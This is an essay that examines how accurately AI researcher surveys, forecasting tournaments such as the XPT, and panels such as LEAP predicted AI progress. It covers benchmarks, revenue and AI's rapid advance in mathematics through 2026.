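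The differences are small, however. If he had judged one more milestone as met, and researchers had given it a 10% chance, the score would have risen by 0.025, almost the whole gap between 0.21 and 0.24. Three months after the release of ChatGPT, he marked "High marks for a high school essay" as not met, and another judge could easily have disagreed.

Someone who knew only that researchers expected nine of the 32 milestones, and gave each of the 32 a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.22, close to the researchers' 0.21. The researchers' opinions about which milestones would come first therefore barely improved their score. Drawing straight lines between the stated probabilities, instead of rounding as Levermore did, also gives them about 0.22, so the rounding does not explain why the improvement was so small.

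The researchers did know something about which milestones would come sooner. Half of the eight milestones they considered at least 50% likely came true, compared with a quarter of the other 24. Levermore tested this by shuffling the forecasts among the milestones and got a much worse score of 0.31. But he shuffled them only once and got an unlucky result, since the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27 under his scoring rule.

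His result also describes only half of the respondents. He used the answers from people who were asked to name years, because the others were asked for the probability of each milestone within set periods, and even the shortest period, ten years, had not yet ended. For a computer-written top-forty song, those who named years expected an even chance after ten years, while the others gave a median chance of 27.5% within ten years. In a sample of ten milestones, Levermore found that forecasts from the probability version were later for five, earlier for two and no different for three. The other half of the respondents may therefore have expected fewer than nine milestones by 2023.

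### Were the researchers surprised?

The forecast of nine milestones was close to the result of ten because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The total could therefore be nearly right even though many researchers said that language models had astonished them.

Six of the ten milestones that Levermore judged met had come early, since the researchers had not expected even odds of meeting them until 2026. Five of the six involved language or speech: writing good Python code, transcribing speech, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, and explaining a game-playing program's moves. The sixth was generating video from a photograph. Four other milestones were still unmet after the date by which the researchers had given them even odds: winning at *StarCraft*, winning at *Angry Birds*, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry.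 The researchers had been especially confident about *Angry Birds*, giving even odds of success within four years and 90% within six.

The survey's total could therefore look fine even though a specialist in language was badly surprised and a specialist in robotics might have been disappointed in the same years. Whether "AI researchers" were surprised depends on their field, and an average over 32 assorted tasks hides these differences, which people most want to know about.

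The periods differ too. Levermore's analysis stops in February 2023, the month before GPT-4 came out, while Todd's evidence that almost everyone underestimated AI covers the 18 months to October 2026. Forecasts can be about right for six years and then fall behind when progress speeds up.

Levermore's test also depends on what "feasible" means. Nobody can observe whether a laboratory could have done something it never tried. If a leading laboratory could have built a champion *Angry Birds* player in 2020 but didn't try, the researchers' forecast was correct, but Levermore's method counts it as an error. He acknowledged that his count of ten was probably too low for this reason, and because laboratories may keep results private.

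The judging is also open to hindsight bias. Levermore had to decide in 2023 what the researchers had meant in 2016 by answering a question "well", and he knew both what they had predicted and what ChatGPT could do. Someone who has just watched a chatbot answer questions fluently may think this milestone has obviously been met. A judge can also make the opposite error, because a system that would have amazed people in 2016 may seem mediocre once they are used to it. Levermore published his reasons for each decision and called them somewhat subjective. The result would have been more trustworthy if several judges who had not seen the forecasts had worked from criteria written in 2016.

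Scoring the forecasts again would be much more informative today. By the summer of 2026, ten years after the survey, the even-chance date had passed for 28 of the 32 milestones, and the ten-year forecasts from the other half of the respondents could also be checked. Even a good score would be weak evidence that the HLMI forecasts are accurate, since skill at forecasting particular tasks a few years ahead may not carry over to something much larger and more distant.

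### What the field expected and what it could have known

A survey is the best available record of what a field expected on a given date. It can correct false accounts of the past, such as claims that most researchers in 2016 thought human-level AI was imminent, or that most thought it was impossible. It also helps settle whether a result surprised informed people in general or only the few who wrote about it.

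Whether the result was foreseeable depends on the evidence available at the time, not on how researchers read it. In 2016 the median researcher gave programs that write Python well a 10% chance of being feasible by 2019 and a 50% chance by 2026. By Levermore's judgment, they existed by early 2023. The researchers may have overlooked signs of faster progress. Or their probabilities may have been exactly right for 2016, before the transformer was published, and the early arrival was one of the outcomes they had allowed for. The survey answers would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking what the papers of the time supported.

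Averaging the forecasts also hides any respondents who read the evidence better than the rest. The 2023 forecasts for HLMI varied very widely, although all the respondents had access to the same literature. Few seem to have realised how much they disagreed, since only 10% thought their date differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's. The main questions asked for numbers but not reasons, so nobody can tell whether those who gave early dates had a good argument or were just enthusiastic.

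Expertise in building AI does not make the respondents experts in forecasting it. Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She still defends asking for them, arguing that governments have to act on some view of the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own unstated guess. That is a fair defence of surveys as a guide to policy. But finding out whether some people forecast AI better than others requires asking the same people repeatedly, with precise questions that resolve within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* does this with the institute's expert panel, LEAP.

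## Forecasting tournaments and panels

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same precise questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. Since 2021 several groups have run tournaments and similar panels on AI, often with questions that resolve within a few years. Many participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on world events.

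### What fixed questions solve

Organisers write each question, and the rules for settling it, before anyone knows the result. This removes most of the hindsight problem, because nobody has to recall an old forecast or decide afterwards what a vague question meant, and wrong answers stay in the record, as they do in a survey.

Deciding whether a forecast came true can still require judgment. In late 2024 the website AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would, by the end of 2025, rate a model as "high" risk for helping people create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) wrote in *AI 2025 Forecasts* the next month that they would be unable to settle the question, but Epoch AI, a research group that helped grade the answers, later counted it as a yes. Even a test score can need interpreting. In 2023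 a model that could run its own programs scored 84.3% on the MATH benchmark. Forecasters disagreed about whether the result counted, because the people whose scores served as a comparison had worked without calculators.

The choice of questions matters more. Organisers tend to pick benchmarks that current systems fail, because the others make uninteresting questions. If the record is 7% and forecasters expect 13%, their forecast can be at most 6 points too high but up to 87 points too low, so nearly all big surprises will be scores above the forecast.

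The questions can also fail to cover the event that people later care about. The first contest described below had two questions on language benchmarks, two on vision and two on inputs to AI progress. Answering all six perfectly would not have meant predicting ChatGPT, which appeared five months after the first deadline.

### The jump of June 2022

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose group had built MATH, started that contest in the summer of 2021. He hired forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and asked them to predict the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in each of the next four years. For MATH in 2022 they predicted 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. According to Planned Obsolescence, they had thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school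 to professional level, they predicted 57%, and the best model scored 68%. Their predictions were slightly too high on one of the two vision benchmarks and slightly too low on the other.

Steinhardt would have done worse than the forecasters. In 2021 he was surprised that they expected 52% on MATH by 2025, and he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%.

The MATH error was so large partly because of timing. Google published Minerva, which scored 50%, one day before the deadline, when the previous published record was still about 7%. If Google had waited two more days, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' mistake was to be so sure of a narrow range, because a single paper can raise the record a long way when hardly anyone has published an attempt at a benchmark.

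The next round of forecasts was more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results. The best MATH score was 69.6%, and he had put the chance of a lower score at 41%. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, and he had put the chance of a lower score at 66%. Both results were near the middle of his range. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better than he did. The MMLU result again fell far outside the Hypermind forecasters' range, although they had an extra month and could read Steinhardt's published forecast, in which he warned that theirs was too low.

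Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. For MMLU he had expected most of the gain to come from scaling up, and it did. For MATH he had listed most of the improvements that mattered but had forgotten that bigger models would also train on more data. By his estimate the largest gain, about eight percentage points, came from training a model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, which he had only roughly anticipated. That is a good record, but it covers only two questions.

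A reader who took part on Hypermind commented that he skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

### Experts, superforecasters and two simple rules

The much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 people in 2022, about half superforecasters and half experts, to forecast AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

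By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on three language benchmarks, including QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts.

| Benchmark | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
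| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each outcome between two and three and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same few language models raised all three scores, so the table is closer to one piece of evidence than three, and it favours the experts by perhaps three to one. If the three results were independent, they would together favour the experts by about 17 to one.

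There were also very few AI specialists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists five specialists and about thirty superforecasters for a question on whether artificial general intelligence would exist by given dates.

The experts may have done better partly because they had more recent information. The superforecasters' first forecasts gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50% in the summer of 2022. Steinhardt suspects that the experts had heard about Minerva in time. If so, the superforecasters were missing public information, which is easier to fix than poor judgment.

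Another part may have been general optimism about technology. On green technology the errors went the other way, with both groups expecting too much progress and the experts further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. These were different experts, but people who join a field tend to believe in it. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

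The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules that required no knowledge of the subject. One predicted no change, and the other continued the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

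This result is less damning than it sounds, because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules are hard to beat on those. The "no change" rule can never foresee a breakthrough, because it always predicts that there won't be one. It must have done badly on the language benchmarks, where scores rose more than even people who expected a rise had thought likely. The average over 38 questions mostly reflects accuracy on those where little changed.

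The participants would have made better forecasts by extending trends in at least one important case. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and experts by 6% to 20%. Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. Both groups put the most expensive run of 2030 at roughly $100 million to $180 million, but leading models already cost hundreds of millions by early 2026. Growth in compute had driven much of the progress in language models, so anyone who expected that growth nearly to stop would also have underestimated the models.

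### Forecasts for a single year

AI Digest ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, when many people were asking whether AI progress had hit a wall. The questions were about the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited 421 respondents, mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. The group was atypical in that most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected human-level machines by 2030.

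| Question | Figure given or known at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
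| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The RE-Bench forecast was almost exact. The benchmark scores the code a model starts with as 0 and an expert's reference solution as 1, so respondents correctly expected AI to go from well behind the expert's solution to slightly ahead of it. The match slightly overstates the forecast's accuracy, because the final score covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks two newer models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

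Several of the other errors began with inaccurate starting figures. The organisers told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had expected the same gain of 27 percentage points from 45%, they would have forecast 72%, which would have halved their error.

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, were too high. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open and reported a score of 71.7%, but the organisers did not accept that figure because they believed the model had had five attempts at each problem. Some respondents reasoned from 72% anyway, which may partly explain the error.

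Respondents who explained their low Cybench forecasts often said only that the tasks looked hard, and hadn't extended the existing trend. Many also expected laboratories to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. This prediction about disclosure turned out to be wrong.

The revenue forecast is the most surprising, since it came from people who expected unusually fast progress. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date here too, because its largest part dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Respondents often assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so most of the error remains even after correcting the starting figure.

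### Grading a forecast by its speed

When a forecast has a fixed deadline, it is marked wrong even if the event happens just a month late. State of AI Report's *Predictions* found that its failed yearly predictions were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2018, for example, its authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The authors defend the strict deadline because they think a prediction only counts as a forecast if it can be wrong about timing.

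Another option is to measure how fast events are moving compared with the forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might progress from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace for each numerical prediction they had made in the scenario. If a gain forecast to take six months took a year, the pace would be 50%.

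In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario's events would take about eighteen months. In July, using preliminary data, they raised the estimate to about 75%, which shortens that to about sixteen months.

The exact figure depends on how the graders, who were assessing their own forecasts, averaged the results. In February they averaged by category, such as compute or revenue. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse guide. The graph they first published of their forecast for time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, contained an error and rose too quickly, which would have misled anyone who relied on it. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph but at 104% of the pace in the central version of their model.

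The individual results resemble those of AI Digest's survey. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best was 74.5%. Its revenue forecast was much more accurate than the survey's. It predicted $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Its revenue forecast for September 2026 was too low, however. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by then, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

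Todd also points out that the scenario was its authors' most likely single course of events, which came earlier than their median, so they already thought reality would probably run behind it. A pace of 75% is a good result for a scenario that many readers took for science fiction, but the forecast was still too fast. The grades so far cover only the period before AI takes over AI research, and the scenario's boldest predictions are about what happens after that.

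### Asking the same people again

The exercises above mostly questioned people once or over a few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, sends the same people a new survey every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's aim as tracking what experts and the public believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects, and why they believe it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry. The rest were economists and staff of policy think tanks, so most of these experts don't build AI.

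Questioning the same panel repeatedly avoids a problem with the surveys of AI researchers, where a forecast date can shift because different people answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that it may also show which experts change their minds most sensibly when new evidence arrives. In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from the previous summer about how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose modestly, by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, but 15% of the participants went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level.

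The panel has so far underestimated AI progress in programming. In November and December 2025, the organisers asked it to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new OpenAI model scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. Todd gives an even higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

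That set had only 15 problems. The expert forecast of 14% amounts to about two of them, and the new model's 33% to five. A reader commented that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different ones between them, so the new model added only two to what AI could already do. The forecast was still much too low, but each problem changed the score by almost 7 percentage points, so forecasters should have given a wider range.

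The spring survey asked for forecasts of the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The expert median implied a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. In October Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track.

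Panel members also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

Most of the misses in early results like these will be underestimates. A forecast of the highest score by the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. This bias can't explain a five-year forecast coming true in weeks, but it is a reason to wait for the full results before deciding how cautious the panel is.

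### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters can be overconfident whether they expect fast or slow progress. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers 30 questions about 2027 and 2030. For the numerical questions, he asked for a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

Years before the answers were due, Carlini (2025) showed in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* that these ranges were overconfident. Each respondent claimed to be 90% sure, but the ranges were so narrow that at most about half of the respondents could turn out to be right. If, say, half the respondents predicted a number between 10 and 30 and the other half predicted one between 40 and 60, no more than half could be right, whatever the answer.

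Hindsight can't affect this result, because it doesn't use the outcome, and it applies to optimists and sceptics alike. It doesn't show which individuals were overconfident, though, and his readers were volunteers who may have had little practice in giving ranges. Practice seems to matter, since Steinhardt, who has some experience, had almost the same median for MATH in 2024 as the XPT's AI experts but set his upper limit at 97.5%, compared with their 95%. He says most novices underestimate how wide such a range has to be.

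### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly over-optimistic, and Todd suggests that a forecaster who expected whatever these leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

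The order of the first two groups fits the XPT, where superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts did to all three language results. This is likely because superforecasters earned their reputation on world politics, where it is usually right to assume that things will stay much as they are. But LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly agree, and in spring 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress on one important question. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

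The company leaders' good result needs more careful interpretation. Some of their forecasts are about unreleased models that they have already seen. They also tend to speak loosely, as Dario Amodei did about AI writing 90% of code, whereas the superforecasters had to give probabilities under fixed rules. And the leaders always predict fast progress, which was bound to look accurate when progress was fast but would have looked foolish in a period like the late 1980s.

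A forecaster's record over a few years may also have little connection to their views on the longer future. In the XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with the probabilities people gave for various catastrophes by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, because only one of them thinks the benchmarks measure something important.

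### Did it help to extend the trend?

The evidence is mostly encouraging. The trend rule was competitive with all the forecasters in the XPT, and neglecting the trend was one of the main faults in the Cybench forecasts. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 drew partly on overall trends and were much better than his expectations in 2021. He thinks effort mattered too, since his earlier impression of experts came from hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were formal, with small rewards for accuracy.

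Todd blames his slow forecasts of early 2025 on two mistakes in reading trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also had the wrong picture of how scores grow. On the curve he had in mind, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A benchmark that goes from 2% to 4% in one year should then reach about 8% the next, whereas adding the same two points again gives 6%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

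But a trend rule doesn't work before scores have started to rise. In 2021 the MATH record had been stuck at about 7%, and extending that line would have produced an even worse forecast than 12.7%. The rule also fails near the top of a benchmark, where only the hardest or faulty problems remain. Respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that scores usually climb quickly once they start rising, and overshot on SWE-bench Verified as a result. Between these two stages, the forecaster must choose which stretch of the curve to extend, and the fast and slow trends of early 2025 led to very different forecasts.

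Errors have not shrunk steadily either. The forecasts made in 2022 and late 2024 were much better than those of 2021, but LEAP's programming forecast of late 2025 was again less than half the true figure, even though the panel had years of earlier underestimates to learn from. Simply raising every forecast to correct for this would also be risky. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* mentions an analysis of 64 AI questions, published in July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive signs that Metaculus forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred, but a year later the MATH result was four times the forecast.

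### Are benchmarks easier to forecast than effects?

Epoch AI concludes from the AI Digest survey that respondents were mostly right about benchmarks but had mixed results on AI's wider effects. They underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. They correctly thought it likely that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for hacking and for models acting on their own, but gave only a 30% chance to the "high" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Epoch AI attributes the mixed results mainly to a lack of good data on AI's effects. Anyone can extrapolate from public benchmark scores, but there was little data to extrapolate from on questions such as how much a chatbot helps a novice with biology.

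The outcomes also differ in what determines them. A high benchmark score requires one laboratory to build a good model and someone to test it. Revenue depends on the choices of millions of customers, and public concern depends on what else is in the news.

However, the size of the gap depends partly on how one measures it. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, which limits how far off a forecast can be, while revenue has no such limit. One way to compare the two is to convert benchmark scores to odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. On Cybench, respondents expected 62% of problems to be solved and the outcome was 82%, which is 2.8 times the expected odds. They were off by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8 on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, and by a factor of 1.9 on revenue. By this measure, the revenue forecast was only slightly worse than those for OSWorld and SWE-bench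 Verified, and better than the one for Cybench.

Later results make the rule look even weaker. LEAP's forecasters were far off on one benchmark, while Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Employment and output change slowly, so it is hard to improve on a forecast of no change. Accuracy may depend instead on whether a quantity has a long, steady record or has just started to change, and benchmarks and effects can each be of either kind.

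Even an exact benchmark forecast may be of little use for predicting whether a model can do real work. Epoch AI notes that the problems in RE-Bench are tidy, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. The respondents who correctly predicted a score of 1.1 could still have disagreed about whether a model with that score could do a researcher's job.

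## A case in full: AI in mathematics, 2022 to 2026

In mathematics, AI systems went from good benchmark scores to real research within about a year. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard in a contest for school students. In November 2026 another system, working with a mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Forecasters had made written predictions before almost every step, so their errors are unusually easy to follow.

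### Contest problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six hard problems each year for teenagers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 XPT tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold by 2025 and experts gave it 8.6%. Around that time, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were arguing about how suddenly AI would improve. Yudkowsky gave the same event at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it about 8%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

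All of them thought a gold medal unlikely, but to different degrees. The result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by two to one and over the superforecasters by about seven to one. It doesn't settle Yudkowsky and Christiano's argument about sudden jumps, because two DeepMind systems had already finished one point short of gold in July 2024. Anyone forecasting after that could have put the chance of gold in 2025 above 50% from public results alone.

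Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath is much harder. Its unpublished problems can take a specialist hours or days, and the best models solved fewer than 2% of them when the benchmark came out in November 2024. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected less, and only 23% of its experts thought that models would master the benchmark by the end of 2030. The best score reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026.

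Measured in odds, 94% is 33 times Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. The worst benchmark forecast in the AI Digest survey was off by a factor of 2.8. Odds exaggerate errors near the top of a scale, but reaching 40% a year early had already shown the forecast to be badly wrong. Todd had also assumed that a model might master difficult problems with known answers and still lack the insight to solve open ones. That was reasonable to believe in 2025, but it proved wrong within months.

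### The million-dollar problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven "Millennium" problems and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, and several groups had forecast when AI would solve another. Todd reports the median from the December 2024 researcher survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the LEAP panel's medians for 2030 and superforecaster Dan Mayland's own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* adds the experts' figure for 2040. Users of the play-money site Manifold traded on *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, and Metaculus users answered isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) and a companion question about the date.

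| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI researchers | AI solves such a problem around 2054 |
| July 2025 | Manifold traders | 31% before 2030 |
| August to September 2025 | LEAP experts | 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| August to September 2025 | LEAP superforecasters | 20.5% by 2030 |
| 2025 | Dan Mayland | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus users | Next problem solved in September 2031, with a 38% chance that AI solves it |

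Todd himself gave 7% by December 2027. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), required the AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The software company Opper asked six AI models *Will an LLM solve any Millennium Math problem before 2035?*, and all six answered no.

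Two technology executives made better forecasts. Mayland recalls that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and that later press coverage pointed to the Navier-Stokes equations. The problem was right and the date was nearly right, although a rival company solved it first. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress on open problems. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called it "pure fantasy".

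Hassabis's remark influenced Mayland's forecast more than anything else, and Mayland describes having to decide whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating. An outsider could hardly do more, because the public had only the word of Hassabis, who knew what his staff were trying and how far they had got.

Mayland's 2% for 2027 shows a different problem. The institute must wait at least two years after a solution is published before accepting it, so he saw that a success in 2026 or 2027 would come too late to count. Although an AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026, his 2% may still earn an excellent Brier score. Even the forecasts for 2030 could be scored as correct denials, since the institute took seven years over the Poincaré conjecture and a similar delay would end in 2033. Some of the panel's caution may therefore have been about the institute's delay rather than AI's ability, but nobody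 can tell how much from the medians.

### Six months in 2026

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the start of the sequence to 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known question about distances between points. Expectations still varied by subject. In June, *Scientific American* published Howlett's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (2026), about attempts to solve the equations of fluid flow. According to its subtitle, new results challenged AI's promise there and suggested "a more human path forward".

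The next advance concerned prime numbers. The Riemann zeta function takes a number with a real and an imaginary part and returns another number. The inputs that make the function zero, called zeros, determine how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some simple exceptions, all the zeros have a real part of exactly ½ and so lie on one line, called the critical line.

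Howlett reports in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that in August Anthropic's staff told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model soon gave up and turned to a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. It tried 650 ideas that failed, and had 60 copies of itself do the checking. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was impressed by the idea behind the result, but said that "even being very optimistic" he saw no pathway from such methods to a proof of the hypothesis.

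On 8 September OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It proved that a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that it develops infinite values after a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof, directed by the company's mathematicians. They checked it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument.

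Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof and published results on related equations at the same time. The UCLA mathematician Terence Tao wrote that they had pushed forward "one of the major promising approaches" to blow-up, which he credited to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa (Tao 2026). So specialists already had a good idea of how someone might solve the problem, even if few expected a solution that year.

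On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger Navier-Stokes result, also checked in Lean, in which the fluid blows up without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that the strategy was clear and followed one of the expected paths, but that the writing still needed work. The proof is valid, but the institute's rules delay the award of the prize.

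In September Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*), which showed that checking a huge proof need not take years. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on open problems. One of them proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weak form of Riemann's conjecture, in the form of the statement that every nontrivial zero lies within ⅜ of the critical line. Nobody had previously proved a bound smaller than ½, the edge of the region where these zeros can occur.

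On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an altered one. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false argument.

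### When could anyone have seen it coming?

In 2024, the idea that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis still sounded remote. Häggström quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT as saying that year that an AI able to do so was "not one I'd want to meet", and that jobs for mathematicians would then be the least of anyone's problems. That September, Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day prove it.

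Forecasts of when the hypothesis would be resolved moved much earlier during 2026 but were still years too late. In November 2025, 21 Metaculus forecasters had estimated December 2059. The estimate on the site's main question about it was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had fallen to 2035 a few days before the announcement. Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the announcement.

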